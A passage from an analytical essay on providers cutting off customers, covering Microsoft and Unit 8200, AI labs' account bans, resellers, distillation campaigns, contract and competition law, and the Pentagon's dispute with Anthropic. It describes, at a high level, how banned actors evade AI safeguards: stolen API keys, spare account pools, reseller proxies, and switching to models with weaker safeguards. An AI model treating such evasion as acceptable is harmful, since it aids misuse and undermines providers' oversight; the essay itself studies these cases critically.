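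Most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military appears to have continued. Smith said the decision did not affect the company's work protecting Israel's cybersecurity. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid complained that Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services for one unit, according to *Microsoft block israeli military cloud ai services palestine protests*, techyes' copy of an article from The Verge.

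Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. According to the Guardian's later report, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appeared to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so it is not certain that AWS received the data.

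The unit had seven weeks between the article and the cut-off. If Microsoft had frozen the storage on the first day, it might have stopped the transfer, but it would have acted on an accusation it had not checked. It would also have kept the recordings on its own machines, which its critics did not want.

Microsoft ended its own part in the work, which a company can reasonably want to do whatever the customer does next. The unit also lost AI services that it would have had to replace. But there is no public evidence that it recorded fewer calls. Other large cloud providers would probably have had to refuse the work too for that to happen, and they showed little interest in discussing it. EFF had written to Google and Amazon about their human rights commitments, but Google gave no substantive answer and Amazon did not acknowledge the request.

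### Who is behind an AI account?

AI labs cut off far more customers than cloud companies do. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The increase does not show that misuse grew at the same rate, because the total covers several kinds of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, and a single reseller may open thousands of accounts.

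The account holder may also be a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a criminal group, who stole AI keys from companies they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another hacker, who targeted European political parties and media, used only stolen keys for a month and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic has to disable a stolen key, but this also stops the owner's software from working until the owner replaces the key.

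Resellers make it even harder to tell who is using a model. They open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to people the lab would turn away. Some also cheat their buyers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic log-ins and sold them to other resellers.

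Some users do not know which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, had passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, who Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, had asked for an analysis of camera footage that tracked a single person. If Anthropic's account is right, its ban on Chinese customers did not prevent Claude from being used for this surveillance, and the user had probably never tried to get round the ban.

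### What happens after a ban?

A well-funded customer can prepare for a ban by opening spare accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used two pools of accounts in a campaign to copy Claude, and quickly moved its traffic to the second pool when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, and calls the campaign the largest it has measured. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can close them all at once.

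Zhipu, another Chinese lab, gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking skills because the model's safeguards got in the way. But its employees then turned to two models they thought had weaker safeguards: Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company as Fable, and another American lab's leading model.

The Russian influence operation Stop News also returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI disrupted its work and wrote about it in October 2024, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). Its operators now made far fewer images with OpenAI's models and used other companies' AI tools for videos. The French agency VIGINUM also noticed a sharp fall in the operation's AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it.

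Stop News reached few people in 2025. Its main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts got more than four retweets. The operation probably had little reach in 2024 either, so these low numbers aren't evidence that the ban worked. OpenAI lowered its original estimate of the operation's 2024 reach after other researchers found that its supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional.

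The operations that OpenAI reported on 8 October 2026 depended even less on AI. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covers one group from Russia and another from Iran. Both reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from. OpenAI says it does not allow access from Russia.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published was the employees' own research. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, but they also created fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI rated the operation's impact Category 5, the first it had disrupted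 at that level (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026)).

OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled influence operations from before AI. A ban takes away a tool for writing and translating, but the Russian operators still have their website, contacts and staff. Exposing the centre may have been more useful, since employees who had acted in good faith could then leave.

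The Iranians had already published most of their work. They used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. A ban cannot remove those articles. OpenAI shared information with the authorities but did not publicly name the outlets, so readers cannot tell which articles to distrust.

### What can the labs' own reports prove?

The labs choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical ones. These reports can show that a banned group came back or that someone used a stolen key for three weeks, but not how often either happens.

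These reports also cannot show how often bans succeed. OpenAI knew that Stop News had returned because it recognised the operators. But if a banned user gives up, moves to an open-weight model or returns with a better disguise, the lab sees no further activity it can connect to that user, so it cannot tell which happened. None of the reports has a comparison group like the one in the Parler study.

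The labs have reasons to publish impressive cases, which make their safeguards look effective and can support policies they want. But they also publish embarrassing details, such as Anthropic's voluntary disclosure that Alibaba simply moved to its second pool of accounts. The labs' reports would be more informative if they included how many banned users later turned up at another lab. The labs already share some findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that harmful activity is seldom limited to one platform, so a single lab's figures are bound to be incomplete.

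On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency with no AI product to defend, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The software, originally designed to test companies' defences, lets AI agents carry out much of an attack.

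Labs can disrupt resellers, at least for a while, but they cannot disable an open-weight model on an attacker's own machine. The agency did not say how many attacks relied on resellers and how many on open-weight models, so it is unclear how many the labs could still disrupt. Anthropic alone had banned millions of accounts earlier that year. The bans were clearly not enough to stop attacks from rising, though attacks might have risen further without them.

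The agency also found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The organisations under threat can probably do more than the labs to reduce the harm from these attacks.

### When a cut-off works, and what delay is worth

A cut-off stops the most harm when the people causing it have few alternatives. Parler struggled to find another host, so losing AWS stopped the company for a time, but its users had ten other fringe sites to choose from.

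Cutting off an AI customer does more to prevent harm when the model is hard to replace. Someone who wants help with a fraudulent email can use almost any model, including one that runs on a laptop, but breaking into a well-defended system may require one of the few best models. Losing access to all of those could be a serious setback for an attacker until an open-weight model could do the same work.

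Speed matters because some harm cannot be undone. One of the ShinyHunters intruders went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud system in about three hours. A lab that reviews suspicious accounts once a week would be too late to stop an intrusion like this. It would need software that acts within minutes, but that software will also make more mistakes than a careful investigator.

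Providers can also close off alternatives by acting together, as Anthropic and its cloud partners did when they withdrew Fable. Competing labs have no such arrangement for people they ban. They could share more evidence, as Anthropic did when it sent its findings on a dating-app scam to labs whose models the scammers had also used. But a shared blacklist could cut off someone listed by mistake from every supplier at once.

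Even when harmful activity only moves elsewhere, the delay may be useful. AWS feared violence at the presidential inauguration, and suspended Parler nine days before it. Breaking up even one group planning an attack would have been very valuable, though nobody has shown that the suspension did so. Delaying hackers gives organisations time to repair their systems, but many of the weaknesses the British agency described are old, and an organisation that has ignored one for years may not use a few extra weeks. Delay was much less useful in the Israeli case, where the unit apparently moved its recordings before the cut-off began.

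### The cost of banning the wrong person

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals. In the second half of 2024, it received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4% (Anthropic, 2025). The rate could have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it became better at correcting them.

The 42,000 accounts are less than 0.4% of those Anthropic banned in those six months, but this probably understates the error rate, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Many of the other accounts were presumably fakes whose owners had no case, but some honest users will have given up or gone to another company. The figures also don't show how long successful appeals took, which may matter more to a business than whether it eventually won.

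A wrongful ban usually hurts an honest customer more than a correct ban hurts a reseller. Anthropic found one proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, so losing any one of them would barely affect the network. An honest customer may have a single account with months of work built around it.

This is a reason for labs to start with narrower measures when they are unsure, such as blocking the suspicious request or asking for proof of identity, and to have a person review appeals quickly. How many mistakes are acceptable depends on what the ban achieves. If banning resellers only delays them by an afternoon, a few wrongful bans may do more harm than the policy prevents. A lab could reasonably accept more wrongful bans to keep its best model from someone who is close to breaking into a power grid and can't get a comparable model elsewhere.

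## What legal protection does a cut-off customer have?

A customer that cannot persuade its provider to lift a ban can take legal action, but probably won't get its service back quickly. Most contracts let the provider suspend service before a dispute is resolved. Competition law helps mainly against a dominant provider, and Europe's cloud rules help customers who want to switch providers more than those who have been cut off. If a government ordered the cut-off, the customer usually has to challenge the government rather than the provider.

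### What the contracts promise

AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI all have wide contractual powers to suspend a customer. Their contracts differ more in what happens afterwards.

| | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice takes effect | When AWS posts or emails it | When the customer receives it | When OpenAI sends it |
| Restoring service after a suspension | No commitment | Reasonable efforts once the cause is fixed | Reasonable efforts once the customer has fixed the problem |
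| Right of appeal | None in the agreement | None in the terms | In the separate usage policies |
| Data after termination | 30 days to retrieve it in some cases | No retrieval period | Deleted within 30 days |
| Most the customer can usually recover | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Disputes | Arbitration for US customers, courts for EU customers | Arbitration | Arbitration |

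OpenAI's later agreement, dated 1 January 2026, keeps the arbitration requirement, the cap on damages and the 30-day deletion rule, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* from ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms.

Under AWS's agreement, an email counts as notice "whether or not you actually receive the email". If a company's email runs on the suspended account, the notice might therefore be valid even though the company cannot read it.

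A suspended customer also has little right to an explanation. Anthropic must give details of a breach when it terminates a contract over it, but not when it suspends access. Its commercial terms don't require it to hear appeals, although it handled hundreds of thousands in early 2026. OpenAI tells users "You can appeal" in its usage policies, as quoted by ConductAtlas, and the May 2025 agreement made those policies part of the contract. But OpenAI promises only to "work to make things right", which would be hard to enforce.

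The limits on damages matter most to a small company that depends on one supplier. Suppose a start-up pays Anthropic $5,000 a month and loses $2 million in sales because Anthropic wrongly terminates its contract. Anthropic's terms cap damages at $60,000 and exclude lost revenue, so the start-up might recover much less than the cap. If Anthropic had only suspended the account, the terms would exclude all liability.

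These limits have exceptions. AWS's caps do not apply to EU customers' claims of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and OpenAI makes a similar exception for all its customers. California law governs most of the two labs' contracts, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the California Supreme Court held that a company cannot cap its damages for wilful injury, although it can still cap them for an ordinary breach of contract. A customer could therefore recover more by proving that its provider invented a violation as an excuse to drop it, but that is difficult to prove without the provider's internal documents.

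Customers with more bargaining power can get better terms. The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government approved for its agencies in April 2026 lets OpenAI suspend service only if the law requires it or there is a security emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. A breach of OpenAI's policies alone is not enough. OpenAI must also keep performing the contract during a dispute. Some of these protections come from federal procurement rules, so an ordinary business could not expect to negotiate all of them. But OpenAI's acceptance of them suggests that a lab can operate without the power to suspend a customer over every alleged breach.

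### Why is an emergency order hard to get?

A company that needs its service back quickly will want an injunction, since damages would come too late. The arbitration clause is often its first obstacle. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires up to 60 days of informal talks before either side can start arbitration. Either side can go to court for an order "to stop unauthorized use or abuse of the Services", but that exception is far more useful to OpenAI than to a customer who wants access restored. Anthropic's terms require 45 days of talks but leave both sides free to seek "equitable relief", which includes injunctions, so its customers have a clearer route to court. AWS's American customers can ask an arbitrator to restore service after sending AWS a letter describing their claim. Courts can sometimes protect a customer until arbitrators are ready, as Nayara asked the Delhi court to do.

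The customer then has to pass the test that Parler failed, which includes showing that it is likely to win. That is hard when the provider wrote the rules and can usually find a violation. A temporary restraining order is the fastest kind of injunction, and Balasubramani, writing on Eric Goldman's blog, called a breach of contract that justifies one "a rare animal".

Most business losses are financial, so an American judge may also refuse an injunction and leave the customer to sue for damages, even though its contract caps them. England's Court of Appeal was more generous in *AB v CD* (2014), a dispute over a licence for an online marketplace, holding that a judge could treat damages as inadequate because the contract limited them. The English approach would help a start-up that might not survive until trial, though a court could reasonably answer that the customer had agreed to the limit.

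A customer is usually better off suing before the service stops. Judges are more willing to preserve an existing arrangement than to order a company to restart one, and a customer that still has service can gather evidence and prepare an alternative. Cursor's 76 days would have been enough time for this, but Windsurf had only a few days, which was hardly enough.

### When does US law require a company to supply a rival?

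Competition law could in principle override the contract, but American companies can normally choose their customers, and even a monopolist can usually refuse to supply a competitor. The main exception comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had sold a joint ticket for years with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It ended the arrangement, then refused to sell Highlands lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The court upheld a jury verdict for Highlands because the larger company had given up profitable sales to hurt a smaller rival and had no convincing business reason.

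The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor complained that Verizon had deliberately given those companies poor service. The court rejected the competition claim and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of the law. Verizon had never supplied these services voluntarily, so its reluctance to share them did not suggest that it was sacrificing profits to destroy a rival. The court also worried that companies would invest less if they had to share what they built, and that judges would end up setting prices.

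The federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, set out a strict test in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). The supplier must have ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, and must be refusing to sell the customer something it still sells to similar customers. Its only conceivable reason must be to give up short-term profit so that it can earn more later by excluding competitors.

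*New York v. Facebook* (2021) is also a fairly close precedent. Facebook used to deny API access to apps that copied its main features, and a group of states sued. Judge James Boasberg ruled that a general policy of refusing competitors was lawful. He accepted that cutting off particular apps that already had access might be unlawful, but the states had sued too late to challenge those cut-offs.

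Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf partly fits *Aspen Skiing*. Anthropic had supplied Windsurf voluntarily, Windsurf offered to pay for all the capacity it needed, and Anthropic went on selling to Cursor. But Anthropic was also short of capacity and understandably reluctant to supply OpenAI, so it had conceivable reasons other than excluding a competitor. Windsurf would also have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, or was close to getting it, even though customers could switch to Google's Gemini.

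Cursor would have had a similar problem in a case against OpenAI, because it could still get Claude. The case would be stronger if one lab's model did valuable work that no other model could match for a year or more. A court would then want to know how many customers Cursor had lost, whether they had tried other models, and what OpenAI's executives had written about the decision before they announced it.

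US law is much stricter when competitors, such as rival AI labs, agree to refuse a customer than when one company decides to on its own. The customer would need evidence of an agreement, and Parler lacked that evidence when it accused AWS and Twitter of conspiring.

### Europe's test for refusing access

European law also generally lets companies choose their customers, but it places more duties on dominant companies. The leading case, *Bronner* (1998), concerned an Austrian newspaper that wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability* lists the three conditions the newspaper had to meet: the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, it had no objective justification, and access was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The newspaper lost because it could deliver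 by post or sell through shops.

In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice made the test easier to meet in cases against digital platforms. The energy company Enel X had an app, JuicePass, that helped drivers find charging stations. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking's refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025).

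Google argued that JuicePass did not need Android Auto because its use had grown without it (Van Bael & Bellis, 2025), which would have been a good defence under *Bronner*. But the court distinguished a delivery network that a publisher had built for itself from a digital platform created for other companies to use (Clifford Chance, *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice*, 2025). A dominant company that refuses access to such a platform can break the law even if the other company could survive without it.

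The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) may help customers who have already had access to a platform. *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a dominant company is likely to be acting unlawfully if it opens a platform to others and later hinders some of them. But the court also accepted that a company can refuse access if it would compromise the platform's security or integrity.

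A lab that sells access to its model through an API has opened it to outside developers, so a rival would argue that *Android Auto* applies rather than *Bronner*. The lab could answer that Enel wanted its own app to work on Google's system, whereas a competing lab wants to buy access to the model itself and perhaps learn from it. No court seems to have decided between these arguments. The rival would also have to prove dominance, which European courts usually presume when a company has at least half the market. That would probably be easier in a narrow market, such as models that can find serious software flaws, than in the market for all AI models.

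If the lab were dominant, the case would depend largely on whether it could have protected itself another way. OpenAI distrusted Cursor's new owner, but in December 2026 it agreed to keep supplying Cursor under stronger protections. A regulator could use an agreement like that as evidence that a complete refusal was never necessary, though OpenAI could reply that the protections did not exist in August.

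Authorities can sometimes act before a cut-off takes effect. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new terms that would have kept competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp, while it investigated whether the terms were lawful. But WhatsApp's position in messaging is much stronger than any lab's position in AI models, so a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic could not count on the same help.

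### The gap in the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act is meant to keep cloud customers from being trapped with one provider. According to The Next Web, since September 2025 customers have been able to switch on two months' notice and move their data and other digital assets within 30 days, and from January 2027 providers cannot charge them for switching. The move can take longer if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The provider must help with the move and keep the service running during it.

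These rights begin when the customer decides to leave. The Next Web pointed out, in discussing Cursor, that the switching rules do not protect a customer "whose provider decides to leave". Such a customer could give notice to switch as soon as it learns of a planned cut-off, then demand help with the move. That might work if the provider had given 60 days' notice, but not if it had already suspended the account for a breach or under sanctions.

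The Data Act also presumes that a contract term is unfair if one business imposed it on another and it allows termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. A court has to consider whether the customer could reasonably have found a comparable service. But the rule concerns terms about data, so it may not apply to a clause that only ends access to an AI model.

It is also unclear whether the switching rules cover model APIs. The Act applies to services that give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic" computing resources. An API customer shares the lab's machines and can quickly buy more or less of their capacity, but it buys answers from a finished model and has little control over the machines that produce them. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that nobody had ruled on the question, and there appears to have been no ruling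 by early December. Even if the Act applies, customers could take their prompts, outputs and settings but not the model, because the Act lets providers keep their trade secrets. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the switching rules for some older contracts, which would not solve either problem.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives cut-off customers some protection. A company that handles personal data for a customer must return or delete it, as the customer chooses, once the service ends. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* has a clause on this. But the right does not cover data that isn't personal, and a provider that has only suspended an account can argue that the service has not ended yet.

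The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give specific reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or content that breaks their terms. A European company in Parler's position could rely on this. Online platforms, which publish their users' material, must usually also hear complaints and accept outside dispute resolution, but a cloud company that only stores files does not have to. These duties apply to decisions about content, so they would not have helped Windsurf, which lost most of its supply for commercial reasons.

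### What can a customer do about a government?

If the government ordered the cut-off, the customer will probably have no good claim against its provider. AWS disclaims liability for failures caused by "acts or orders of government", and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar exception. The provider could challenge the order, but it may prefer to negotiate with officials who regulate the rest of its business. Anthropic negotiated in June 2026, and its customer Legion sued instead.

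American customers usually challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary ones. But Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act, one of the laws the government cited against Anthropic, from such challenges. A customer like Legion would therefore have to argue that officials had exceeded the powers Congress gave them or had violated the Constitution. Those arguments are harder to win than the argument that the government's evidence was weak.

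A company on an EU sanctions list can ask the EU's General Court to annul its listing. The Council of the EU then has to support its reasons with evidence, but the sanctions normally stay in force during the case, which may take more than a year.

Customers in Europe also have some protection against foreign sanctions. An EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran and Cuba. Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone and internet provider, ended its contracts with the Iranian bank Bank Melli in 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the bank could rely on that law in a civil case. A provider can still end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it has to prove that it wasn't. The court also allowed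 a provider to argue that keeping the customer would expose it to disproportionate losses, and a large cloud company with most of its business in the United States might well succeed with that argument.

Officials sometimes press a company to drop a customer without ordering it to. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA), an American gun rights group, accused Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, of pushing insurers and banks to stop working with it after a mass shooting at a Florida school. The NRA said she had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not threaten those companies to punish or suppress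 the group's views. To tell threats from persuasion, judges consider the official's words and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened and whether the official mentioned consequences.

Parler would have struggled to use this ruling. Khanna publicly called on Amazon to deny it service, but a single member of Congress has no regulatory power over AWS. AWS also had its own evidence of violent posts. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court threw out a case because the plaintiffs could not show that social networks had removed their posts because of pressure from officials rather than on their own judgement. A customer has a better case if an official privately threatened its provider with an investigation and the provider dropped it the next day.

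A customer who wins on the law may still get no money. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. This legal protection also covers only people's views, so it would not help a company that officials wanted cut off because they suspected it of spying.

### Better procedures, and the case for acting at once

The usual proposals for reform are notice, written reasons, an appeal, time to retrieve data and a cut-off no broader than necessary. Most of these have precedents. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil liberties groups and academics drew up in 2018 for social networks, call for notice, reasons and an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. AWS already gives some departing customers 30 days to retrieve data. OpenAI promises in its agreement to make reasonable efforts to "narrowly tailor" a suspension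 in a security emergency.

Advance notice can defeat the purpose of cutting a customer off. An attacker who learns when a lab will close his account can finish the attack before then or open another account, and a customer storing evidence of a crime can move or delete it. When the danger is real and immediate, a provider has to be able to cut a customer off before giving notice.

That is a good argument against advance notice in an emergency, but a much weaker one against the other protections. A provider could block access at once, send reasons within a day and have a person outside the original team review the case within three days. The suspension would end unless the reviewer confirmed it by then. The reasons might have to leave out how the provider detected the misuse, since an attacker would learn from that. The customer could usually download its files while everything else stayed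 blocked, unless the files themselves were dangerous, such as stolen passwords.

Providers would also be tempted to call every cut-off an emergency. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence could discourage that, and so could making providers pay damages for invented emergencies. Small providers might find this expensive, but AWS, Microsoft and the leading labs could afford it.

Few commercial cut-offs are urgent enough to need the exception. Anthropic could have given Windsurf 60 days' notice without putting anybody in danger.

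## Does using cut-offs as leverage weaken them as a safeguard?

A provider that cuts off customers for commercial or political reasons may find it harder to stop dangerous ones later. It can stop misuse only on machines it controls, so it loses that power when people stop depending on its service. Each cut-off that looks like an attempt to pressure a customer or rival gives other customers a reason to prepare a replacement or leave. As they do, more money goes to alternatives, including open-weight models that no provider can switch off, and banned customers have more places to go.

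The reasoning is plausible, but the effect seems slow. Governments and companies announced many plans to reduce their dependence on American providers after the cut-offs of 2025 and 2026, but there is much less evidence that customers have left.

### Power at a chokepoint

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states exploit this kind of dependence. International networks for money and information tend to grow unevenly, so most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. It can also deny an adversary access, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". Their two main examples are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments.

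The theory of weaponized interdependence is about states, but *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term in a way that could also cover companies. Under that definition, any "actor" can weaponize interdependence if its position in a network gives it a bargaining advantage over others. The US government used a chokepoint in June 2026, when its order to one company removed Claude Fable 5 from customers worldwide. Anthropic had used a smaller chokepoint against Windsurf a year earlier.

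Farrell and Newman also raised the possibility of overuse, since states that lose access will look for a way round the hub. In 2014, after Western politicians talked of excluding Russian banks from SWIFT, Russia's central bank began building a replacement. But the replacement still had few foreign users in 2022, so Russia was hurt when the European Union removed several Russian banks from SWIFT.

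People can also be reluctant to leave a service that has treated them badly. Many Iranian developers returned to GitHub once it lifted its restrictions.

An AI model should be easier to leave than SWIFT, because a programmer can change models without persuading anyone else to change, while a bank needs the network that other banks use. Customers stay with a leading lab mostly because of the quality of its model and the work of adapting their software to another one. The lead in quality shrinks whenever a competitor or an open-weight model catches up.

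### When is it worth leaving?

Suppose a firm can use either a hosted model or an open-weight one that it runs itself. The hosted model is better, and is worth $2 million a year more to the firm. But a sudden cut-off would cost the firm $20 million in lost sales and emergency repairs. On average, the firm does better with the hosted model if

yearly advantage > yearly chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off

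With these figures, the firm should stay while the chance of a cut-off is below 10% a year (2 ÷ 20). If news of a cut-off elsewhere raises its estimate from 1% to 3%, its expected loss rises from $200,000 to $600,000 a year, and it still stays. A firm that gains only $400,000 a year from the hosted model would leave, because its limit is 2%. The customers who gain least from the better model therefore leave first.

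The firm can also stay with its provider and prepare for a cut-off. Suppose it spends $300,000 a year keeping an open-weight model tested and ready, which reduces the loss from a cut-off to $5 million. The table shows how much better or worse off the firm would be each year, on average, than if it used only the open-weight model.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Hosted model, no backup | Hosted model with backup |
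|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$1.8 million | +$1.65 million |
| 5% | +$1 million | +$1.45 million |
| 10% | $0 | +$1.2 million |
| 20% | −$2 million | +$0.7 million |
| 40% | −$6 million | −$0.3 million |

The backup is worth buying once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 2%, and a firm that has the backup should stay with the provider until the chance reaches 34%. Many worried customers will therefore prepare without leaving, so the provider's sales will hardly change. But the provider will have lost much of its leverage, because a cut-off would now cost the firm $5 million instead of $20 million.

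Cut-offs have weakened less as a safeguard than as leverage. They work as leverage because they disrupt the customer's work, and as a safeguard because a banned user can't do the same harm with another model. The safeguard weakens when backup models become good enough to do that harm. Honest customers can unintentionally speed this up by paying for better open-weight models. When they move their work to those models, the provider can no longer see it and won't notice if one of their employees starts misusing AI.

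The example omits the cost of switching. If switching would cost the firm $3 million, spread over three years, the hosted model is effectively worth another $1 million a year, and the limit without a backup rises from 10% to 15%. The example also treats a $20 million loss as only ten times as bad as a $2 million loss, although the larger loss might bankrupt the firm. A cautious owner would therefore leave before reaching the calculated limit.

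The chance of a cut-off is the hardest figure to estimate, because there have been few cases and their causes differed. An American law firm and a Chinese-owned game studio should use different estimates. A firm that runs an open-weight model also faces risks, including security failures and, if it rents its machines, suspension by its cloud provider.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its suppliers in 2026. Officials said they feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude, although the company had never cut off the department. If customers leave because of what a provider could do, this should be a strong example.

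Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for this work were looser than Anthropic's ordinary ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack their own targets. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses".

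Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Pentagon officials thought the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military action. Amodei repeatedly offered to help them move to another company.

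On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, though the government later conceded that he had no legal basis for banning contractors' other business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude.

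### Could Anthropic have disabled Claude?

Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

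Anthropic said it had no "kill switch". It gave the court evidence that once it delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence. The model also does not change on its own. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

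Anthropic therefore had much less control over the Pentagon's Claude than over the public version of Fable, which it withdrew within hours. Its bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms that it could not enforce technically, and it could not directly see whether the Pentagon followed them.

The government changed its argument during the case. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. This narrower worry is more reasonable, since testing can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. But it applies to any supplier of AI models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind.

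### Two courts reach different results

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside one of the two designations. That designation was based on a 2010 law concerning sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand.

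Lin's best evidence was the government's own conduct. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model, for sensitive work. Officials who expected sabotage are unlikely to have done either. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Anthropic had not asked for that. Anthropic accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its other case, that the Pentagon could choose its contractors.

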